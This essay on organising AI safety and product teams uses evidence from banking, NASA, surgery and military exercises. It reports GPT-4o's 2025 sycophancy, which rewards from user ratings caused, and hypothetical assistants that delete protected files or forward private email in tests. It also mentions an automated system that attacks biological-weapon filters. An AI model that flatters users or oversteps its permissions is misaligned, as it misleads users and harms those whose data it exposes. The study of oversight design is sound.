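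It is hard to tell how much of this the risk officers caused. A cautious company may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous bets, so the appointment could be a result of the company's caution. The study has some evidence for this. Companies with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other companies did. They seem to have kept their appetite for risk despite the crisis.

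Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent attitude like this, and the link remained. A change of attitude could still explain it, since a frightened board might hire a strong risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they admitted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. I would therefore treat the study as moderate evidence that strong risk management reduces risk, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

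The index is weaker evidence about reporting lines, because none of its six items records who the risk officer reports to or who sets the officer's pay. It mostly measures rank, pay and the board's attention. Every company in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but in 2009 only 43.5% of those officers were among the five best-paid executives. An AI company that gives its safety team a separate boss with little standing should not expect the results of the high-scoring banks.

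Share price is also a worse measure of harm for AI companies than for banks. When a bank's bets fail, its shareholders lose money and the share price drops within days. But much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who own no shares in the company.

### What the GPT-4o launch says about advice

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a test case for whether hearing people's doubts is enough. OpenAI published two accounts of it. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention expert testers, who appear in the fuller account of 2 May.

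The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them individually. One was a new reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

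The update passed automated tests of mathematics, coding and personality, among other areas. The user trial measured clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI later admitted that neither was good enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to stop a release. Expert testers also did informal "vibe checks" of the model's character, but their doubts did not automatically block a launch.

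The advice itself was vague. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly identify it. Some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It writes that "we decided to launch" but doesn't name the person or committee that made the decision. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers.

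Advice was clearly not enough here. Like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, the doubters had no numbers to support them, because nobody had built the test that might have produced some.

It is less clear that an independent safety team would have done better. Its head would have seen two sets of good results and a report from testers that the model felt slightly off, and she might well have approved the launch. The power to delay the launch would have been more useful to her than a permanent veto, because she could have taken a week to find out what the testers meant and have someone write a test for it.

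Neither account shows any sign that testers kept quiet to protect their careers, so the case is better evidence for giving safety concerns formal authority than for taking decisions about testers' pay and promotion away from product managers.

The episode also provides no evidence about how common false alarms are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and testers may have had similar misgivings about some updates that turned out fine. Outsiders seldom learn about such cases. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out, the public does not know how often someone's objection has changed a launch.

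OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, hallucination, unreliability or personality problems, and said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It also planned to test for sycophancy, to offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and so many people relied on it for personal advice that OpenAI concluded there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

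These changes are sensible, and the new rule on blocking directly addresses the mistake. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour or who that person would report to. Somebody still has to decide whether a vague doubt is serious enough to stop a release, and a manager who badly wants to ship will tend to decide that it isn't.

### Leike's statement

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is often cited as evidence that OpenAI overrode its safety staff. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his claim that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point.

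Leike's statement should be taken seriously because he led the company's alignment work and saw its priorities from the inside. But he was also a party to a long dispute, and in the passages that Goldman and Kahn quote, he does not name a launch that should have waited or a warning that someone ignored. His statement is good evidence that a senior safety leader had lost confidence in the company's priorities, but much weaker evidence about any particular decision.

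Superalignment's experience also only partly supports the case for independence. It was already a separate team, yet it did not get the compute it was promised. A separate team is not independent in any useful sense if other people can withhold its resources. In the quoted passages, Leike urged OpenAI's employees to bring about a "cultural change" and did not ask for a new reporting line.

### Independence without distance

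Critics of independent safety teams reply that these teams learn about problems too late, don't understand the technology well enough and become obstacles that everyone else tries to work around. The Columbia board's findings partly support this criticism.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had separated the engineers who studied system-wide safety from its mainstream engineers, and that their work was not vigorous enough to affect the shuttle's design. The board still recommended more independence. The finding and the recommendation are compatible because a reviewer can work closely with the people under review without depending on them for pay or budget.

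The Aerospace Corporation independently verified that rockets were ready for launch and confirmed this beforehand in a formal letter to the Air Force. It employed about 3,200 people, including 2,200 technical staff, and had its own laboratories. Its staff joined a project while the Air Force was still setting design requirements, followed it through to the countdown and studied the results after the flight. According to the board, the corporation faced no pressure over cost or schedule.

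An AI company could copy the arrangement on a smaller scale by seating safety researchers with the team training a model while the head of safety sets their pay and funds their tests. If a company instead put its safety staff in another building, showed them the model a week before launch and let the head of research set their bonuses, the team would be physically separate but would have no independence and little knowledge of the model.

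Reviewers who sit close to a team may also come to side with it, a risk the board worried about among quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center. A separate reporting line removes the financial reasons to go easy on colleagues, but reviewers may still do so because they like them.

Adequate funding would mostly resolve the complaint that an independent team lacks technical knowledge. The team needs researchers good enough to build models themselves, compute that other teams would like to use, and protection from later cuts. Vaughan notes in her NASA chapter that the agency hired more safety staff after Challenger and then cut them again when budgets tightened.

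The worry about obstruction is harder to answer. A product manager may share an early doubt with an adviser but hide it from someone who can stop the launch. A safety authority with no responsibility for the schedule, like the one the board proposed, has little reason to care about the consequences of a delay. The political scientist Todd La Porte, whose argument appears in the same NASA volume, warned that organisations doing dangerous work can become too obsessed with safety. NASA would fail in its mission if the shuttle never flew, just as it does when the shuttle has an accident.

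A company can reduce the friction by publishing its safety thresholds before a project starts and by limiting how long the safety team can delay a launch without approval from someone above both teams. But that person then has to weigh the risk against the delay, and at most companies it is the chief executive, who also wants the launch to succeed. That is the main reason to let the head of safety take a dispute directly to the board.

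## The case for keeping the teams distinct and linking them closely

People who favour distinct but linked teams accept much of the argument for independence, but they think the connection between the teams matters at least as much as the reporting line. A head of safety who can take a dispute to the board still has to know what is happening in the teams that build and run the models. Supporters of this approach also want the teams to keep their different ways of working. A safety researcher may spend six months on a failure that occurs once in ten thousand conversations, while a product manager has to deal with this week's complaints. If each worked like the other, the company would probably do both jobs worse.

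### Lawrence and Lorsch's study

The classic evidence for this view comes from the organisation theorists Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch. Their 1967 article *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* compares the sales, production and research departments of six plastics firms whose products and technology were changing quickly. They used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations.

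The departments worked under very different conditions. Production staff could tell within hours whether a process was running properly, but researchers might wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. Lawrence and Lorsch expected each department to develop habits that suited its conditions. They measured differentiation by comparing departments on four attributes:

- how formal the department was, for example how many rules it had and how closely managers reviewed its results
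- how far ahead its members looked
- whether they cared most about customers, costs or science
- whether they put the task or their relationships with colleagues first.

To measure integration, they asked executives to rate how well each pair of departments worked together, on a scale from full unity of effort to relations that could not be worse. They judged a firm's success by its growth in profits and sales over five years and by the share of its sales from new products.

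Lawrence and Lorsch expected that departments that differed more would work together less well, and within firms this tended to be true. But in the two most successful firms, departments were very different from each other and still collaborated well.

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, also studied food and packaging firms. The successful container maker had a stable market and needed less differentiation. Its departments were much more alike than those of the best plastics firms, but about as well integrated. Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that the right amount of differentiation depends on a firm's surroundings, so their work does not support keeping every pair of teams far apart.

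Safety and product teams at AI companies look more like the plastics firms' departments. OpenAI's product staff knew within a weekend that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, while a researcher studying deception in models may wait years for a clear answer.

### How the best firms connected their departments

The successful plastics firms had departments whose job was to connect the others. The successful food company gave the job to individuals, while the container maker mostly left it to ordinary managers. Effective connectors had an outlook between those of the departments they linked. For example, they thought further ahead than the sales staff but not as far as the researchers. They also believed their bosses judged them on how well the whole product did.

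Lawrence and Lorsch also studied how people handled disagreements, by asking managers how well various proverbs described behaviour in their firm. Managers in the successful firms more often described *confrontation*, meaning that people stated a disagreement openly and worked on it until they had a solution. In weaker firms, people more often smoothed the problem over or let the more powerful side win.

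The third difference was who had influence. In the best plastics firms, specialists and middle managers shaped many decisions because they knew the most about the technology and the market. At the container maker, senior managers knew enough to make more of the decisions themselves.

In the case of the coding assistant that deleted protected files in 3 of 200 trials, a connector who understood both the test and the customers' contracts could bring the safety engineer and the product manager together four days before launch. They could discuss what another thousand trials would require and what a customer would lose if the fault occurred. They might agree to launch the assistant on time without the ability to delete files, rather than smooth the problem over by writing "monitor after launch" in the release notes.

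### How much the finding can bear

Six firms are too few to show that good links between teams caused success. Executives in a growing company may also rate their colleagues more kindly, and a profitable company can afford to hire people to link its teams.

A more serious problem for AI companies is that Lawrence and Lorsch measured commercial success. Sales, production and research all wanted the firm to sell plastics, and none had the job of stopping a product to protect outsiders. At an AI company, a high score for collaboration might mean only that the safety team has stopped objecting. The finding about confrontation partly answers this worry, because people in the most successful firms argued openly. A company that wants to copy those firms should therefore ask both how well its teams get on and how they settle disagreements.

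Later research supports the general idea of linking distinct teams but raises doubts about particular links. *Integrating the Enterprise*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that large global companies balanced their units' independence with cohesion through four kinds of horizontal integration. However, those were business units that did not review one another's safety.

Russo and Harrison (2005), in *Organizational Design and Environmental Performance*, studied a relationship much more like the one between safety and product teams. They asked environmental managers at US electronics plants about their place in the organisation and got complete answers from 169 plants. They then compared the answers with the plants' toxic emissions, weighted by each chemical's toxicity.

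They expected lower emissions where the environmental manager reported directly to the plant manager, and where environmental managers took part in discussions about equipment, design and process changes. Neither made a detectable difference. Tying the environmental manager's pay to environmental performance did not help either. Emissions were lower only where part of the *plant manager's* pay depended on environmental performance.

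This suggests that meetings and reporting lines may not be enough, and that the person running the business also needs a reason to act on the specialist's advice. But further analysis led Russo and Harrison to suspect that emissions had shaped the organisation, rather than the reverse. Managers at a plant with a bad record might invite its environmental manager to more meetings, which would hide any good the meetings did. The same doubt applies to the result about pay.

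Russo and Harrison also describe a semiconductor company that brought environmental staff into early discussions about expanding a plant. The staff pointed out that the favoured design would push the plant over a legal threshold, after which even small changes would need government approval, so the company changed the design. One story cannot outweigh the survey, but it shows how a link between teams can help when the specialist knows a specific fact that the planners don't.

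AI companies would struggle to copy the pay scheme because they have no equivalent of annual emissions figures. A head of product who earned a bonus for having few safety incidents might also discourage staff from reporting them.

### Links in today's AI companies

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* connects departments through shared, public goals. Anthropic writes that many of these goals require people to coordinate "across reporting lines" and hopes that publishing them will force departments to do so. One goal in the 19 October 2026 version is to keep central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027 and use AI to search them for threats. Security staff could hardly do this without the people who train the models.

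The roadmap does not name anyone to connect the teams. Its authority comes mainly from how many people can see it. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text, and outsiders can read most of it and notice when a deadline moves. Anthropic can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them.

Anthropic reported that an automated system it built to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons matched or beat the best attempt by paid outside testers in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic postponed part of another security project from May to September so that staff could work on broader improvements, and later said it had broadly achieved what it set out to do. In October it retired a goal on keeping its models in line with their written principles. One check under that goal, on samples of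 training data, had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

These updates are more informative than a list of promises because they include delays and a check that added little. But they cannot show how much the public goals improved cooperation, since the same staff might have done the work without them. Anthropic decided against setting a new goal with a target date for data retention because it thought other internal processes would move the work forward.

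Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business sit on the council, and leaders in each division carry out its policies. Below them, "responsible AI champions" inside the product groups offer expertise and help colleagues apply the company's standard day to day.

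The council's members are senior enough to give orders in their own divisions, while the champions' role is closer to advising. A separate Office of Responsible AI guides teams whose products could, for example, injure someone or affect access to healthcare. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 of these sensitive cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These figures measure how much work the network does, but to judge whether it works, an outsider would need to know how many reviews changed a product and how many serious faults reviewers missed.

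The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the most detailed division of responsibility. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. It describes an arrangement that a large company can adopt to show that it has allocated responsibility properly:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
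- **Ownership** of the risk belongs to the executives whose work creates it, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the whole system is adequate.

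This comes close to the distinct but linked model. The head of product cannot leave safety to somebody else, and the executive who monitors risk has no product to defend. A company would not fit this arrangement if one executive ran research and was also the only one monitoring risk. That matters for companies like OpenAI, where Glaese is vice president of research and safety, though OpenAI could still fit if another executive monitored risk.

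The code also calls for companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it does not give the monitoring executive a veto. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may choose other ways to comply with the law, and the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. There has been little time to measure results, and comparisons will be difficult with only the 5 to 15 or so companies that the drafters assumed these rules would cover.

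### Cost, power and blurred responsibility

Links between teams take time, and the number of possible links rises quickly as teams are added. Five teams have 10 possible pairs, and ten teams have 45, so a company that connects every pair will soon have too many meetings. Boston Consulting Group's *To Make Companies More Competitive Managers Must Focus on Empowering Their Key Workers* (2014), a press release for a book by two of its partners, describes organisations as "swamped with coordinators, cross-functional committees, interface groups, and overlays".

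Companies don't need to connect every pair of teams, though. The safety team needs a close link with the group that gives a model access to customers' email, but probably not with the one that redesigns the billing page. Boston Consulting Group would still keep connectors, and it wants managers to find the people who already get others to cooperate and give them more power.

The more damaging complaint is that connectors lack power. A connector who can only arrange meetings will have little effect on a product manager with a deadline. Lawrence and Lorsch answered that people with the right knowledge gain influence, but the expert testers' knowledge was not enough to stop the GPT-4o launch. A connector therefore also needs some formal powers, such as the right to order another test or to take a dispute to someone above both teams. This is true even if a waiver authority like the Columbia board's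 handles exceptions to safety thresholds.

Connectors can also have two bosses. Suppose a safety specialist in a product group reports to the product manager but follows standards set by the head of safety. The product manager wants her to finish a new filter by Friday, while the head of safety wants her to investigate a strange test result. If she works on the filter and the test result turns out to be serious, each boss can blame the other.

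A company can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which boss makes the final decision on what. The product manager might set an employee's ordinary tasks, while the head of safety decides which tests she must finish before launch and writes her annual review. The two bosses will still compete for her time. That drawback is probably acceptable for a product that could do serious harm, but a company with simple, stable products may manage with a checklist and an occasional call.

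### Four questions that divide the three views

Supporters of embedding, independence and close links agree on more than their slogans suggest. Nearly all of them want safety staff to see a model early and product staff to understand its dangers. They part on four questions, which evidence from other fields can help to answer:

- **Do joint exercises change what people do at work?** Supporters of close links hope that teams who have rehearsed an alarm will handle a real one better. Supporters of independence suspect that people who cooperate in a drill may still give way when a valuable launch is at stake. If safety staff already work in the product team every day, a drill may add little.
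- **Does exchanging roles spread knowledge or wear down judgement?** A safety researcher who spends three months in a product team will learn how it makes decisions. She may also come back less willing to challenge her friends there, especially if she hopes to get a permanent job with them.
- **Does shared work create cooperation that lasts?** Embedding depends heavily on the idea that people who build something together come to trust each other. The trust might end with the project, or extend only to the few people who took part.
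- **Should a company reduce the differences between the teams' norms or preserve them?** Embedding tends to bring the teams' habits closer together, while an independent team can keep its own standard for how much evidence should delay a launch. Supporters of close links would let the standards differ but have both teams agree beforehand on how to settle a dispute.

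## Whether joint exercises change how teams work together

Armies rehearse more than most organisations because they fight rarely and learning everything in battle would be too dangerous. At the US Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, a visiting brigade of several thousand soldiers spends about two weeks fighting mock battles. Its infantry, tanks, artillery and supply units have often trained separately, and a plan that makes sense to each of them can fail when the infantry attacks while the artillery is still moving.

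### How the Army runs an exercise

A permanent opposing force plays the enemy. Its soldiers know the desert, fight there all year and try to win, so visiting units soon learn which parts of their plans would work only if the enemy cooperated. Weapons fire lasers, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles record the hits, which settles most disputes about who shot whom. Experienced soldiers called observer-controllers follow each unit and take notes, but do not give it orders.

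After a battle, the observer-controllers lead an after-action review, the Army's name for a debrief. Wharton Executive Education's *After-Action Reviews* (2021) dates the method to the 1970s, when the Army developed it to help soldiers learn from successes as well as mistakes. The soldiers who fought do most of the talking, going over what they meant to do, what happened, why the two differed and what they will do next time. A commander may discover that the supply unit never received his change of plan, or that a lieutenant saw the enemy coming and assumed headquarters already knew.

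Then the brigade fights again, often within days, and finds out whether it has fixed the problem. A company copying the Army would probably be tempted to drop this second round, because it is easier to gather executives for one afternoon a year than to bring them back a month later.

The centre's good reputation among soldiers does not prove that it works, because the Army does not randomly choose which brigades train there and which stay at home. Studies of smaller teams provide better evidence.

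### What the combined studies found

Researchers usually report the effect of training as *d*, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). If *d* is 0.5, the average trained team scores higher than about 69% of untrained ones.

In an influential 2008 *meta-analysis*, Eduardo Salas and colleagues combined the results of many studies, covering 2,650 teams, and found that team training moderately improved performance, as well as what people knew and how they worked together. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) included only controlled experiments, from 51 articles that tested 72 training programmes in laboratories, hospitals, aviation, the military and universities. The programmes had large effects on performance,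 which shrank to medium ones when McEwan and colleagues removed the most extreme studies.

Salas distinguishes this kind of training from *team building*, in which colleagues get to know each other, clarify their roles and work through problems. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Team Training Save Lives?* reports that team building improves performance little or not at all, though companies worldwide pay for it. An AI company should therefore not expect much from an away day where safety and product staff cook dinner together, because they need to practise something they will have to do at work.

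In health care, *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) sorted the results of team training into four levels: whether trainees liked the course, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether patients or the hospital benefited. Training helped on all four, with effect sizes (*d*) from 0.37 to 0.89. Fierce Healthcare's *Team training for healthcare staff can reduce patient death, medical errors* says the analysis covered 129 studies and 23,018 people, and reports 15% fewer deaths and 19% fewer errors.

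Studies of the fourth level are scarcer in some parts of medicine. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, a 2026 review, found that training reliably improved communication and teamwork. In one study, teams took 16% less time to resuscitate patients. But no study in the review measured deaths or complications, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the clinical evidence low to very low.

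Training different professions together seems to help. *The effectiveness of improving healthcare teams' human factor skills using simulation-based training* includes 47 studies of mixed groups. These groups generally did better than groups from a single profession, perhaps because they are closer to everyday practice. This is a modest argument for including both the safety team and the product team in exercises, so that neither has to guess how the other will react.

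### What a debrief adds

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli set four conditions for a debrief. Participants have to work things out for themselves instead of listening to a coach, and the purpose has to be learning, with no punishment. The discussion must be about specific events and draw on more than one source of information, such as several people's memories or a video.

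A meta-analysis of debriefs combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 teams and individuals. Those who held debriefs performed better than those who did not, with an average effect size (*d*) of 0.67, or 0.54 without three samples that had suspiciously large effects. A typical session took about 18 minutes, so even the lower figure is a good improvement for the time spent.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the main result as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a shift in rank, so the average group that debriefed would do as well as a group at about the 75th percentile without debriefs, 25 points above the middle. It would not necessarily finish the work 25% faster or make 25% fewer mistakes.

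The more detailed results are less certain. Debriefs seemed to work best when a team met to improve its performance as a team and researchers measured the whole team (*d* = 1.20), but the effect fell to 0.55 without two extreme samples. The effect was about three times as large with a facilitator as without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. It was also smaller with objective measures (0.58) than with performance ratings (1.07).

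Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a slightly larger overall effect (*d* = 0.79). The Australian Catholic University rates both meta-analyses highly in an evidence summary for health care teachers, but notes that the studies in the earlier one were of mixed quality and their results varied widely. Many of those studies had not assigned people to debriefs at random.

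Hughes and colleagues found that health care training worked less well when it included feedback. This may be compatible with Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's finding on debriefs, since they would not count an instructor simply telling people how they had done as a debrief. People may learn more from reconstructing an event than from being told how they performed, but the meta-analyses do not test this directly.

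For an AI company, the main limit of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis is that only 6 of its 46 samples came from real work, and the rest came from simulations. The teams had about five members on average. Debriefs probably help a small group do a task better the next time, but the analysis is much weaker evidence that they help two departments settle a dispute over a launch.

### Surgical deaths in two health systems

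The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, has good records of deaths, which are easier to judge accurately than teamwork. In 2006 it began a national training programme for operating-room staff. According to Infection Control Today, the programme used practices from aircraft crews and started with two months of preparation at each hospital. Staff learned to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, using a checklist. The organisers then coached each hospital's team through quarterly interviews for a year, according to AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research.

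*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had joined a medical team training programme with 34 still waiting to join, using data on 182,409 operations between 2006 and 2008. The annual death rate fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Each additional three months in the programme was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

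The VHA did not choose at random which hospitals to train first. Paddock notes in a news report on the study that it may have started with those that seemed to need the training most, and the death rates are consistent with this. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended with 14. Some of the trained hospitals might have caught up without the training, because a hospital with an unusually high death rate one year tends to have a more ordinary rate the next.

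In Ontario, Canada, the authorities pressed all hospitals to adopt a surgical safety checklist, a short list of points for staff to confirm aloud at set moments in an operation. Hopes were high because an earlier international study, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009), had reported improvements after hospitals introduced one. Complications fell from 11% to 7% of patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

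Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked the province's hospitals when they had adopted their checklists. They then compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption, covering more than 215,000 operations. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

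| | VHA hospitals | Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Team training, with briefings, debriefings and checklists | Adoption of a checklist |
| Comparison | 74 trained hospitals and 34 waiting, over about three years | 101 hospitals, three months before and three months after |
| Operations | 182,409 | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| Change in death rate | Down 18% if trained, 7% if waiting | 0.71% to 0.65% |

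The VHA used checklists as well as training, so its result cannot separate their effects or show that only training saves lives. Ontario's hospitals had only three months to improve, while the VHA's gains grew with each quarter of training. Urbach and colleagues also had no comparison group of hospitals that went without the checklist over the same months.

The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it does not rule out a benefit as large as the one at the VHA. The two health systems also treated different patients, as the gap in their death rates suggests.

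The contrast does support the narrower conclusion that adopting a checklist does not reliably bring the dramatic early gains that Haynes and colleagues reported. One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape thought unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* also describes a debate over whether the earlier gains came from the checklist itself or from a change in culture when hospitals introduced it. An AI company that makes both teams sign a launch checklist could have the same problem as Ontario if the teams tick every box without talking to each other.

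*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes two further studies that give more reason for caution. Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned groups of surgical staff to team training. Deaths fell in both the trained and control groups, with no significant difference between them. The estimate was so imprecise that the training could have cut deaths by more than half, relative to the control group, or raised them considerably. Forse and colleagues found that the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after a training programme, but rose to 1.5% a year later. If the training caused the initial fall, some of the benefit had worn off by then.

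### Training the people who coordinate several teams

Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses belong to different professions but work as one team in one room during an operation. Safety and product teams more often resemble what researchers call a *multiteam system*, in which several teams have their own tasks but depend on each other to reach a larger goal. Research on such systems is weak. In 2018, Salas was still urging hospitals to work on understanding them, according to Medical Xpress' *Team training can reduce patient mortality by 13 percent* (2018).

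Leslie DeChurch and Michelle Marks ran one of the few experiments on the subject in 2006. They had 384 psychology students play a computer simulation of F-22 fighter aircraft, in which a leadership team directed separate teams that had to combine their actions. Some leaders learned to plan how the teams' actions would fit together, and others learned to coordinate the teams during the mission. Both kinds of training made the leaders better at their job and improved coordination between the teams, and groups of teams that coordinated better also performed better.

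In most studies, researchers train the team members, but DeChurch and Marks trained the leaders. A company that sends twenty engineers to an exercise but excuses the executive who makes the launch decision may be leaving out the person whose training matters most. She would also learn things there that she would not learn from a briefing, such as how long it takes for anyone to tell her something is wrong.

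The experiment's participants were students who worked together for only hours, and all of them wanted to win the same battle. No team had the job of telling the others not to take off. The finding should therefore apply better to responses to an alarm during training than to disputes over a launch.

### When the organisers need a particular result

In 2002, the US armed forces spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the US side could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

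The organisers refloated the fleet. They had a decent reason, since thousands of real troops were waiting to practise other parts of the plan. But they also restricted Van Riper. For example, he had to leave air defences where US forces could destroy them, and he could not shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He stopped commanding his side in protest, and the US side won. Van Riper complained that the military would now treat its new ideas as proven. The military later conceded in its own report on the exercise that the limits on Van Riper's side had scripted the outcome.

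Restarting the battle did little harm by itself, because the first result was still valuable and the soldiers could learn other things from a second attempt. The organisers caused the real problem when they stopped the enemy from winning again and still presented the exercise as a test.

The same could happen at an AI company without anyone intending it. Suppose the head of product sponsors an exercise about a flaw found just before a launch. The group decides to cancel the launch, which leaves the communications staff with nothing to practise, so the facilitator announces that the flaw has turned out to be minor and the exercise continues. The participants end up rehearsing a launch, and some of them may learn to expect that safety problems will resolve themselves if they wait.

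The company can guard against this by having somebody with no stake in the launch write the scenario, and by recording the group's first decision before the facilitator changes anything. It should also keep practice exercises separate from tests of the launch process, because organisers can steer events towards whatever people need to practise, but in a test they have to let the process fail if it doesn't work.

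Joint exercises can show whether people know whom to call and what they are allowed to do. They show much less about how people will act when they have something to lose, because nobody loses a bonus or a customer when an imaginary launch slips. A product manager who calmly agrees to a two-week delay in a drill may resist it fiercely when the contract is real. This weakness is hard to remove, even from an honest exercise.

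Debriefs of real launches help with this and are inexpensive. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a *d* of 0.56 in the few samples from real settings, about the same as in simulations once they removed the extreme results. They recommend holding debriefs after events such as project launches. Staff will hold back, though, if their managers use the notes in annual reviews. A company that also needs to establish who was at fault in a serious incident should do so in a separate investigation.

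### What AI companies have said about drills

In December 2023, OpenAI promised that its Preparedness team would run regular emergency drills to see how the company held up under "the pressures of our business and our own culture", as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for calling for drills and recommends at least one a year.

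This is an unusually good statement of purpose because OpenAI was proposing to test whether its staff would act safely when doing so conflicted with business goals. Most of the exercises in the research test whether people who already want to cooperate can do so. OpenAI's test would be harder to stage, for the reasons above, and the research on surgeons and soldiers offers little help.

OpenAI's later *Preparedness Framework* gives further reasons to practise. OpenAI writes that its models' limitations had previously kept them safe to deploy, but that stronger models would need reliable safeguards and "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". It also expected to release models more often, which means more decisions under time pressure and less time to work out who should make each one.

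Plans like these do not show what drills achieved. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often OpenAI held drills, whether executives took part, what went wrong and what changed afterwards. They would also need to know who is responsible now, given the dispute over whether the Preparedness team still exists.

thezvi wants to go further than drills. He would give several groups in the company a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency until people have had time to think. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms, with its default of pausing, is a little like this. Drills suit such a rule well, because an observer can time each step. They would also show whether a junior engineer on a night shift is really willing to stop an expensive training run.

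### An invented exercise before a launch

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to launch its email assistant on Thursday morning. On Wednesday afternoon it runs an exercise about responding to a last-minute warning. The exercise uses another product's schedule so that nobody confuses it with the real launch.

Five people play their own roles: a safety engineer, the head of safety, the product manager, the engineer on call and the executive who decides whether to launch. A facilitator from another department runs the exercise, and two observers keep a timeline. The facilitator and observers know the whole scenario, but participants learn only what they would learn at work.

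| Time | New information | Who receives it | What the observers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | In 2 of 300 tests, the assistant forwarded a private email to a stranger | Safety engineer | Whom she tells, and how soon |
| 2:20 | A large customer has announced the assistant to its own staff | Product manager | Whether people start to describe the fault differently |
| 2:40 | A trial user complains about an email he does not remember sending | Engineer on call | Whether anyone connects the complaint with the tests |
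| 3:00 | With forwarding switched off, the assistant leaks nothing in 300 tests | Anyone who has asked for this test | Whether the group looks for an option between launching and cancelling |
| 3:20 | The customer wants an answer in ten minutes | Executive | Whom she consults before she decides |

The observers measure how long the first warning takes to reach the executive and how long she then takes to decide. They note who took part in the decision and who should have but didn't. They also check whether she is told the figure of 2 in 300 or only that there is "a rare forwarding glitch."

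Speed is a poor measure by itself, since the quickest response is to launch without asking anyone. The company also shouldn't teach people that stopping is always right, so in some versions of the exercise the fault is a false alarm. The safety engineer's test account still has a forwarding rule from another project, which anyone who checks the settings will find. A team that cancels the launch without checking has also made a mistake.

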